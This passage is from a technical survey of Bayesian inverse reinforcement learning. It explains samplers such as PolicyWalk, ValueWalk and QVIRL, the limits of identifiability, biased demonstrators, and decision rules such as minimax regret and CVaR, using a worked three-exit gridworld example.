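where p(R) is the prior and p(D | R), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with reward function R would take those actions. Computing the likelihood requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Ramachandran and Amir assume that it tries to maximise its total reward and follows the same policy throughout, so the observer can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. The usual formula for each action is the Boltzmann-rational model,

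P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. Q*(s, a) is the optimal action value, which assumes that the agent acts optimally after taking action a. Under this model, better actions are likelier and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

The rationality parameter β controls how rare the demonstrator's mistakes are. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, so its behaviour carries no information about its reward. As β grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

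Suppose a demonstrator on the three-exit grid has either the reward function (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), which makes exit B best, or (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), which makes exit A best. The observer considers the two equally likely. The demonstrator goes right, and the observer uses this move to update the probability of each reward function, with β applied to normalised values.

| β | Chance of right under (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) | Chance of right under (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | Posterior for (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) |
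|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.286 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.140 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 0.833 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

If the demonstrator then goes from J to B, the posterior at β = 5 rises from 0.79 to 0.95.

At β = 5, a demonstrator who wants to reach B goes right only 53 per cent of the time, mostly because it waits at S 35 per cent of the time. Waiting for one step and then acting optimally loses just a tenth of the value, so waiting remains fairly likely under the model. Because the single parameter β governs both waiting and picking the wrong exit, the observer would need a very high β to describe someone who never waits, which would also imply that this person almost never picks the wrong exit.

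Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) mention two other models of the demonstrator in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. In the other, the demonstrator acts rationally except for occasional deviations. Each model gives a different likelihood, which is used in Bayes' rule in the same way.

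### A perfect demonstrator goes to B

Now suppose that a, b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator never makes mistakes. It goes to B. Apart from ties, which have probability zero here, it does this exactly when the reward function lies in exit B's cone, where a ≤ 0.9b and c ≤ b. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to that cone.

For a given b, these conditions leave a range of length 0.9b for a and a range of length b for c. The posterior density of b is therefore proportional to b². Scaled to integrate to 1, it is 3b², and the mean of b is

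∫₀¹ b · 3b² db = 3/4.

Given b, the reward a is uniform between 0 and 0.9b, and c is uniform between 0 and b. Since b has a mean of 0.75, the mean of a is 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.3375 and the mean of c is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. All three means were 0.5 before the demonstration, so the trip to B raised the estimate for B and lowered the other two.

If someone then closes B, the observer has to compare a with 0.9c. Given b, both are uniform between 0 and 0.9b and independent of each other, so A and C are each the best remaining exit with probability 1/2. Their average rewards are also equal, since C's average after the detour is 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.3375, the same as A's. Before the demonstration, A would have been better than C with probability 0.55 because it is closer. Seeing the demonstrator choose B over both exits gives the observer no useful information about how A and C compare, and more trips to B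 by the same perfect demonstrator would add nothing.

The answer of 1/2 depends on the prior. If B and C always have the same reward, the trip shows that C is worth the detour too, so C is certainly the best remaining exit. If only one exit has a reward, it must be B, so neither A nor C has any.

### Sampling the posterior with PolicyWalk

Integrals like these can rarely be solved by hand in larger environments, so researchers sample from the posterior instead. Most use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that in the long run visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step requires only the ratio of two posterior densities, and the term p(D), which is hard to compute, cancels out of it.

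PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, moves between reward vectors on a grid of points spaced δ apart.

1. Pick a random reward vector R and use policy iteration to find an optimal policy π for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector R′, with every neighbour equally likely.
3. Compute the action values of π under R′. If another action beats π's choice in any state, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to find an optimal policy for R′.
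4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, p(R′ | D)/p(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R. Then go back to step 2.

In this example, the demonstration is "right, then B", with β = 5 and δ = 0.1. If the walk is at (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and proposes (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), the same policy is still optimal, so the problem does not need to be solved again. The likelihood falls from 0.319 to 0.286, so under a uniform prior the walk accepts the move with probability 0.286/0.319, or about 0.90. It would always accept the reverse move. Moving from (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) does require a new policy, because exit B would be worth 0.45 after the detour, less than the 0.5 for exit A.

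Step 3 saves time because each policy's values are linear in the reward. While the walk stays inside one cone, it can update the values without planning. When it crosses into another cone, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to get within ε of the posterior grows like N² log(1/ε) for N states. The proof requires the maximum reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is no real restriction, since scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But if β stays fixed, smaller rewards imply a noisier demonstrator, so the guarantee applies to a less informative posterior than an observer probably wants. The proof also treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although in the Boltzmann model it varies with the reward.

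Their experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One had stopped learning before it reached an optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and policies based on its estimates lost less value. Neither demonstrator was exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the results are some evidence that the method works even when its model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong.

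The two approaches are also related mathematically. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean or median, because a posterior over rewards often has several peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative.

### ValueWalk

PolicyWalk still has to solve a planning problem whenever the optimal policy changes. ValueWalk avoids planning altogether by walking over optimal action values and working out the rewards from them with the inverse Bellman equation:

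R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′).

When rewards depend only on states, the walk can use state values instead. For example, the optimal values for the reward function (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) were 5 at A, 9 at B, 2 at C, 8.1 at J and 7.29 at S. Subtracting 0.9 times the best next value from each recovers the original rewards of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0. This takes one subtraction per state, whereas value iteration needed 65 sweeps to get from the rewards to within 0.01 of the optimal values.

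At each step, ValueWalk proposes a set of values, computes the matching rewards, and evaluates the likelihood at the values and the prior at the rewards. It also multiplies by a correction factor, because equal volumes in the space of values can correspond to unequal volumes in the space of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made little difference in practice. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but plausible points, whereas PolicyWalk takes small random steps.

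They timed the samplers on gridworlds of three sizes. The table shows how many seconds each sampler took per effective sample, a count that gives less weight to samples similar to earlier ones.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. Much of the speedup came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, since ValueWalk was only 24 times as fast as a version of PolicyWalk that also used it. On the smallest grid, both methods produced matching posteriors.

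That grid also shows why one might want the whole posterior. The demonstrator avoided a dangerous cell with a reward of −30 and headed for a corner with a reward of 10, where the episode ended. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior for the corner included mildly negative rewards as well as positive ones, because someone who goes straight to an exit may want what is there or may just want to leave. In the samples, the corner had a negative reward only when other cells did too.

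ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by representing the action values with a neural network, but this is slow. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, training took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics processor.

### QVIRL

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues introduced a faster method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL). It uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior by searching for the closest member of a convenient family of distributions, in this case Gaussians. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal action value, plus a list of numbers that a kernel uses to compute the value's correlation with other action values. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable, with a penalty for moving away from the prior.

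The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state doesn't change the demonstrator's choice probabilities. The data can therefore reveal the differences between values but provide little information about their overall level.

QVIRL converts action values to rewards with the same inverse Bellman equation as ValueWalk. The equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL therefore takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance, a method Charles Clark published in 1961. The resulting reward distribution is Gaussian, so it can't reproduce a posterior with a long tail on one side or with two separate peaks.

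Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, with five five-step demonstrations in each. They used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference. They also ran AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's 2021 variational method, which learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values. If a method is well calibrated, its 90 per cent intervals contain the truth about 90 per cent of the time.

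| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Return of a policy based on the posterior mean (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as well calibrated as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL is badly overconfident. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Bajgar also co-wrote, likewise found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request next. QVIRL's posterior still differs from ValueWalk's, despite their similar calibration. The action probabilities that the two methods predicted were 0.21 apart on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

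QVIRL also works in environments far too large for the samplers. In Lunar Lander and a highway-driving simulator, it reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods. It also learned from raw pixels in two Atari games, using 20 expert trajectories for each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces only a single estimate. QVIRL predicted held-out expert actions better than IQ-Learn in both games.

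In the gridworld tests, the simulated demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, as QVIRL assumes. The results therefore show that QVIRL approximates the posterior well when its model of the demonstrator is right, but not whether its intervals would contain a person's true preferences 90 per cent of the time.

### Several demonstrators, and preferences between trajectories

The samplers above assume that all the demonstrations come from agents with the same reward function. If they don't, the inferred reward may be an average that doesn't match any of the agents. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer the number of reward functions along with the functions themselves. Gibbs sampling updates one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. In each sweep, their program reassigns every trajectory to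 an existing group or a new one, and then proposes a small change to each group's reward weights.

In July 2026 they reported results on a 10×10 grid containing coloured objects. With 20 trajectories from two types of demonstrator, one attracted to red and one to blue, a run of 500 sweeps sorted every trajectory correctly. With three types, the program found the right number of groups but scored only 0.48 to 0.58 for the assignments, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. One of the grids contained no blue objects, so the demonstrators attracted to blue could only avoid red, and they behaved much like a third type that preferred black. No prior can separate demonstrators whose goals make them behave identically. The perfect result with two types should also be treated with some caution, since runs of 300 sweeps got stuck on worse answers.

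People can also provide information by saying which of two trajectories they prefer. The standard model again uses a Boltzmann formula, but applies it to the discounted returns G₁ and G₂ of the trajectories:

P(trajectory 1 preferred) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

Evaluating the likelihood of a preference between trajectories takes much less computation than evaluating the likelihood of a demonstration, because it requires only each trajectory's return, which is a weighted sum of rewards, and not an optimal policy. Javed and colleagues use posteriors inferred from preferences over demonstrated trajectories, and list designers' stated reward functions as another possible source of evidence.

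On the three-exit grid, the trip to B left open which exit is best if B closes, but a comparison between A and C can settle this. If the demonstrator reliably prefers going to A over going to C, then a > 0.9c, and A is certain to be the best remaining exit. The posterior mean of a rises from 0.3375 to 0.45, and the mean of c falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

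More data reduces uncertainty only up to a limit, which depends on how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues, in their work on invariance, determine exactly what infinite data would reveal. If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer learns nothing about the reward beyond which actions are optimal. An observer who sees only trajectories learns this just for the states the demonstrator visits.

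A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals much more, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on how bad they are. Suppose its reward function is (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and the observer knows that β = 5. At J it goes to B 60.0 per cent of the time, waits 38.2 per cent and goes to C 1.8 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these frequencies, divided by β, is the difference between the two normalised action values. The difference between B and C is 0.7, so b = c + 0.7. The difference between B and waiting is 0.09, which must be a tenth of b because waiting one step loses a tenth of the value. So b = 0.9 and c = 0.2, and the frequencies at S give a = 0.5 in the same way.

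In this example, an observer can eventually learn the whole reward function from a demonstrator who makes mistakes, but can only narrow it down to a cone if the demonstrator is perfect. Estimating a frequency of 1.8 per cent accurately might take thousands of observations, though. If β is unknown, the observer can recover the three rewards only up to a common scale, which is still enough to predict every choice.

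In general, Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, both described earlier. The three-exit grid assigns rewards to states and fixes those of S and J at zero, so neither transformation can change the reward there.

They find that noise in preferences has the same odd benefit. With unlimited comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectory, a noisy judge's choices reveal every reward except those for impossible transitions. If the judge never errs, the choices reveal only the order of the returns, which leaves at least the scale of the rewards unknown. These results depend heavily on the noise being exactly Boltzmann. If people make mistakes for some other reason, such as fatigue, their error rates don't measure value differences in this way.

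### Watching the agent in other environments

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, but it matters when the environment changes, as when exit B closes. The observer can often reduce the ambiguity by changing the environment and watching again.

If the demonstrator goes to C after someone closes B, the observer learns that a ≤ 0.9c. The posterior means become 0.225 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for C. If it goes to A instead, they become 0.45, 0.75 and 0.25.

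*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out the limits of this for rewards on states. It distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises when two functions represent the same preferences, so no experiment could separate them. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in scale and zero point. Experimental ambiguity arises when two functions would produce different behaviour, but only in environments the observer hasn't yet tried.

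Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments to remove the experimental ambiguity. To see why this is plausible, suppose the observer knows that B is the best exit and A the worst, and wants to know where C falls between them. She offers the demonstrator a choice between going to C and taking a lottery that leads to B with probability p and to A otherwise, with all the exits equally far away. If the demonstrator takes the lottery, C is less than a fraction p of the way from A to B. Each choice can halve the remaining range, so ten choices locate C to within about a thousandth of the range from A to B.

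In practice, observers can seldom design environments freely. Amin and Singh show that when an observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is nearly as good as the best possible plan. They also point out that no experiment can rule out that the demonstrator is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent demonstrator might behave in any way.

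Skalse and colleagues credit two further works, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and the study by Cao and colleagues, with finding that behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity about the reward. The results of Skalse and colleagues help explain why, since redistributing reward leaves behaviour unchanged only under particular transition probabilities.

Potential shaping also depends on the discount factor. Suppose the demonstrator's reward function is (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), plus the shaping described earlier, which adds 0.9 for entering the junction and subtracts 1 for leaving it. These terms cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 they leave a net bonus of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for passing through J. Without shaping, exit A would then be worth 0.5 and B 0.45, so the demonstrator would go left. With shaping, B is worth 0.85, so it goes right. Watching the same agent at two discount factors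 can therefore separate reward functions that look identical at one. In practice, experimenters will probably rely more on new environments, because an environment is easier to change than a person's discount factor.

### The feasible reward set

An observer who doesn't trust any prior can report the feasible reward set, which is every reward function consistent with the behaviour. For a perfect demonstrator who goes to B, this set is all of exit B's cone, and the Bayesian posterior is the same set with weights attached.

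The set contains some functions that favour A when B is closed and others that favour C, so the demonstration doesn't settle the choice. The set doesn't show that the two are equally likely, but the figure of 1/2 came from the prior anyway.

Feasible sets can also accommodate imperfect demonstrators without a Boltzmann model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows each demonstrator's policy a limited amount of slack and keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of them. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward function and each falls at most 0.1 short of the best normalised value. If one goes to A and the other to B, then a and 0.9b can differ by at most 0.1. Observing only one of these trips would allow a much larger difference. Like β in the Boltzmann model, the slack limits determine how suboptimal the demonstrators are assumed to be, and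 someone has to choose them.

The set of reward functions alone doesn't determine how an apprentice should act somewhere new if those functions have different optimal policies there. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, classify existing methods by whether they pick one function from the set, guard against the worst one or take an average. They favour averaging, so the functions again need weights. They criticise the usual choice, a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, because it makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. Their own priors remove this bias, so that for a perfect demonstrator, every policy that fixes one action per state starts out equally likely.

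The three-exit grid shows the effect they object to, since exit A is best in 31 per cent of draws from that uniform prior and B in 28 per cent. It is debatable whether this is a defect. If people's goals are independent of the layout, they will choose a nearby exit more often than a distant one, and a good prior should reflect that. Making all policies equally likely requires a prior over goals that depends on the layout, so moving a wall would change the observer's initial beliefs about what someone wants. Lazzati and Metelli's approach makes more sense for an observer who has no beliefs about goals but wants to treat all behaviours evenly.

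### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

People lack willpower, change their minds about the future and fail to foresee consequences. A Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes, but systematic ones like these can make the inferred rewards badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and leave the effects of this mismatch to future work.

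Suppose a demonstrator's reward function is (0.3, 0.2, 0.9), so exit C is by far the best, but the demonstrator wrongly believes that C is locked and goes to A. An observer who doesn't know about this belief compares the true function with a wrong one, (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), using β = 5. The trip to A is 11.5 times as likely under the wrong function. If the observer starts with equal odds, three such trips move them to about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the wrong function. More data of this kind makes the error worse, and the observer can't detect it from the posterior, which is narrow despite being wrong.

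Skalse and Abate have since studied which errors in the model are harmless. An incorrect β is harmless if there is unlimited data. If the true value is 5 and the observer assumes 10, every inferred reward is half its true size, but the preferences are the same. An incorrect β matters when there is little data, because an observer who overestimates the demonstrator's rationality becomes confident too quickly. In the earlier table, a single move to the right gave a posterior of 0.79 at β = 5 and 0.995 at β = 20.

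Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose the true reward function is (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and the demonstrator is impatient, with γ = 0.5. It goes to A because B is worth only 0.45 after the detour. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and the uniform prior concludes that A has the highest reward with probability 0.83. With the correct discount factor, the probability would be 0.50. B actually has the highest reward, as the observer would discover if all the exits were moved next to the start.

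Skalse and Abate prove that in the worst case even a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference, again because of potential shaping. Let Φ be 1,000 at the junction and zero elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, the bonus of 900 for entering cancels the discounted penalty for leaving. At γ = 0.91, the bonus is still 900 but the discounted penalty is 910, and the difference of 10 is larger than any value on the grid. A learner that accepts any reward function consistent with the data could return this one, so methods that allow rewards of any size on transitions are at risk. A prior that favours small rewards, or rewards on states alone, would make this extreme failure unlikely, but it wouldn't remove the milder error in the previous example.

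Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate a demonstrator's biases from its rewards. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into a policy. Many such pairs can produce the same policy. An agent that always goes to B might like B and perfectly maximise its reward, hate B and perfectly minimise its reward, or follow a fixed habit and have any reward function at all. These pairs produce the same actions in every situation, so watching the agent in more environments can't distinguish them, though it can help with the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe.

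Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. The perfect minimiser is no more complicated than the perfect maximiser, since the two differ only by two minus signs. The description we would consider correct may well be more complicated, because it has to specify human biases as well as human preferences. An assistant that accepted the minimiser explanation would try to keep the agent away from B.

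The argument seems correct, but it only rules out inference without assumptions about the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake and can't be derived from behaviour. For example, if someone walks into B and says "wrong door", an observer can learn a lot by assuming that such remarks usually signal a mistake. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time and often predict each other's wishes fairly well, so the practical question is how much an observer has to assume.

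Modelling particular biases may be part of the answer. Bayesian IRL can use any likelihood, so a researcher who knows that someone gives in to temptation, or holds a false belief, can include this in the model. In the example with the lock, an observer who gave the false belief a reasonable prior probability would be less sure that C has a low reward. This works only for biases the researcher thought to include.

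In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a more flexible approach, training a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning procedure. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that its rewards on some tasks were known. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained, and they recommended a middle ground between learning biases from data and specifying them by hand.

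## Choosing a policy while the reward is uncertain

An agent that is unsure of its own objective has to choose a policy, whereas an observer can just report a posterior over reward functions. If the agent will learn nothing more about the reward and wants the highest expected return, it can average the reward functions over its posterior and find the best policy for that average.

### Planning for the mean reward

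A policy with visit distribution f earns f·r under the reward function r. Its expected return over the distribution of reward functions is

E[f·r] = f·E[r],

because f depends on the policy and the environment but not on r. The right-hand side is what the policy would earn if the mean reward function were certainly true. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward function.

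Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, call this the Bayes-optimal policy. Finding it means solving one MDP instead of one per draw. They trained agents to steer a simulated point past nine zones, any one of which might carry a penalty, using either the mean reward or a new reward function sampled each episode. Both methods reached the maximum return, but agents trained on the mean reward learned slightly faster, probably because averaging removes noise.

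The proof assumes that the agent follows the same policy whichever reward function is true. This assumption fails if the agent learns about the reward as it acts, since it can then take different paths under different reward functions.

Suppose that on the three-exit grid exit A certainly gives a reward of 0.5 per step and exit C gives none. Exit B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The mean rewards are (0.5, 0.6, 0), so going to B is worth 0.54 after the detour and going to A is worth 0.50. An agent that cares only about the mean should go to B. But there is a 40 per cent chance that it will then stay forever in a room with no reward, while A carries no risk. The mean does not reflect this risk, since it would be the same if B returned 0.54 for certain.

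The mean also depends on the relative scale of the reward functions. Doubling every reward in the case where B is worthless does not change any preferences within that case, but it raises A's expected return to 0.70, so the agent now goes left.

### Worst cases and regret

A cautious agent can instead maximise its worst-case value, the lowest return that a policy earns under any reward function considered possible. Another option is minimax regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward function, and a minimax-regret agent makes its largest possible regret as small as it can. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write the largest regret of a policy with visit distribution f as

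max over r of (max over g of r·g − r·f),

where g ranges over the visit distributions of all policies.

| Destination | Value if B pays 1 | Value if B pays 0 | Mean | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Both cautious rules choose A, but they would disagree if A's reward were only 0.1. The worst-case rule would still choose A, because B's reward could be 0. Minimax regret would choose B, because the agent's regret could be as high as 0.8 if it went to A but only 0.1 if it went to B. Neither rule uses the probabilities, so the worst-case rule would choose A at 0.1 even if B had a 99.9 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1.

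Minimax regret's choice of A in the original case also depends on the agent having to pick a single exit. Regan and Boutilier allow mixed policies, which choose actions at random. If the agent goes to A with probability 5/9 and to B with probability 4/9, its expected regret is 0.22 in either case, below the 0.40 from always going to A. Mixing doesn't help the worst-case rule here, since any chance of going to B lowers the return when B is worthless.

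When the range of possible rewards is wide, the worst-case rule may not distinguish between policies. If the reward at each exit could be anything from 0 to 1, every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Minimax regret still selects a policy: go to A with probability 0.38 and to B and C with probability 0.31 each.

Regret also has the advantage of not depending on a reward function's arbitrary zero point. In the table's example, adding 1 to the reward of every cell, but only in the function where B is worthless, changes no preferences under either function. But it raises B's return under that function from 0 to 1.11, so B's worst-case value becomes 0.90 and the worst-case rule switches from A to B. Regret stays the same because the added constant cancels in the subtraction.

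Minimax regret is hard to compute because an agent can't work backwards from the future one step at a time, as value iteration does. That would let the imagined adversary choose a different reward function at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead start with a short list of reward functions and find the policy whose largest regret over the list is smallest. They then search for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the list, and repeat until no function gives the policy more regret than those already listed. In the example, if the list starts with the function where B is worth 1, the first policy goes to B. The search then adds the function where B is worth nothing, and the second policy is the 5/9 mixture. No other function in the example gives that mixture more regret, so the search ends.

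Computing minimax-regret policies exactly is practical only for small MDPs, but an approximate method had an average error well under 10 per cent. In a test on 20 random ten-state MDPs, minimax-regret policies lost far less under the true reward than worst-case policies did. The agents also asked a simulated user about the rewards during the test, so the results reflect both the questioning and the decision rules.

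One can also find the policy that does best in the worst case by looking for the least favourable prior, the distribution over reward functions under which even the Bayes-optimal policy earns as little as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with arms numbered 0 to 20. The goal is arm 0 or one of arms 11 to 20, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the goal. If all eleven goals are equally likely, arm 14 is best on average because it is closest to their mean of 14.1. (The paper gives arm 16, and arm 11 for the worst case, but neither follows from its formula.) The least favourable prior puts half its weight on 0 and half on 20, which makes arm 10 the best choice.

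An agent trained only against the current worst case doesn't find arm 10. At arm 0, the worst case is goal 20, so the agent moves to arm 20. The worst case is then goal 0, so it moves back, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by having the agent and the adversary each respond to the average of the other's past choices, a method called fictitious play. It worked on the task with nine zones, but not when the agent had to steer a simulated car.

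### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a policy's average return over the worst share q of possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. It equals the mean return when q = 1 and approaches the worst-case return among reward functions with positive probability as q approaches zero.

For exit B, the worst 40 per cent of cases all pay nothing, so CVaR is zero for any q up to 0.4. For a larger q, the average also includes some cases that pay 0.9:

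CVaR = 0.9(q − 0.4)/q.

At q = 0.5 this is 0.18. It exceeds the certain 0.50 from exit A only when q is above 0.9, so an agent using CVaR goes to A unless it averages over nearly all the cases.

Value at risk, an older measure, is only the return at the boundary of the worst share. At q = 0.5 the boundary return for B is 0.9, because B returns 0.9 in more than half the cases, so an agent using value at risk would go to B, ignoring the 40 per cent chance of getting nothing. Javed and colleagues object to value at risk for this reason and because it is computationally hard to optimise. They prefer CVaR, which depends on how bad the worst cases are and can be maximised efficiently.

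Adding a constant to one reward function, as in the earlier example, would also change CVaR, because it changes which cases count as the worst. Agents that use CVaR therefore still need a common zero point for all the reward functions.

### A stated reward as evidence

So far the distribution over rewards has come from a prior or from demonstrations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead infers it from a reward function that a designer has written down. Designers write rewards with particular environments in mind, so an agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in those environments and not as a definition of the goal everywhere.

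The likelihood resembles the Boltzmann model of a demonstrator:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV).

Here V is the true return an agent would earn in the training environment by pursuing the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A designer is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in training, regardless of how the agent would behave in other environments.

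Suppose a designer writes (0.5, 0.3, 0.9) for the three exits while exit C is bricked up. The robot goes to A, as the designer wanted. Then someone opens C. A robot that takes its reward literally goes to C, which is worth 0.81. But perhaps the designer never thought about C, and its true reward is −1. This mistake would have made no difference while C was closed, so the stated reward doesn't show whether 0.9 or −1 is correct. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, they still are, so the robot does better to keep going to A.

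If the designer had tested the robot with C open, the same stated reward would be strong evidence about C's true value. A designer who wanted the robot to avoid C would be unlikely to write a reward that sends it there. If the designer was choosing between stating 0.9 and stating −1 for C, with β = 5, the probability that C is really worth 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.999.

The posterior is generally hard to compute, because the likelihood has to be compared with that of every other reward the designer could have written, and each of those rewards requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the posterior in two ways. The first is to sample some of the alternative rewards. The second is to work out how an agent would behave in training under the stated reward, then run inverse reinforcement learning as if they had observed β demonstrations of that behaviour.

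"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the designer's reward was for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten to include in the reward. Agents that took the reward literally often went through the lava. Agents using inverse reward design allowed for the possibility that lava was very bad, and entered it substantially less often. This worked even when the agents had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 noisy numbers. It worked less well when the stated reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier's output was not a linear function of the raw numbers, so the agents had to both find a linear reward function that matched the behaviour in training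 and work out how uncertain it was.

This caution came from planning as well as inference. The agents planned for the worst case over a sample of reward functions, since planning for the mean would have ignored how uncertain the reward for lava was. They took the worst case separately for each step, which is more pessimistic than taking it for the whole route but proved more robust. The per-step version needed only one sampled function that gave lava a low reward, whereas the whole-route version needed one that was bad for every type of cell at once. The experimenters also had to choose a zero point, for the reason given above, and got the best results by setting the average reward from training to zero.

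The 2017 experiments used small simulated maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such an agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. In a new environment full of unfamiliar but harmless things, worst-case planning could easily make the agent useless. The agent also depends on having a prior that includes something close to the true reward function.

### BROIL and PG-BROIL

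Brown and colleagues proposed a less extreme rule in 2020 for agents that learn from demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), maximises

λ · mean return + (1 − λ) · CVaR.

Setting λ to 1 gives the mean-reward policy, and lower values give more weight to bad cases. In the running example, with CVaR taken over the worst 5 per cent, exit B scores 0.54λ and exit A scores 0.50, so the agent goes to B only if λ is above 0.93.

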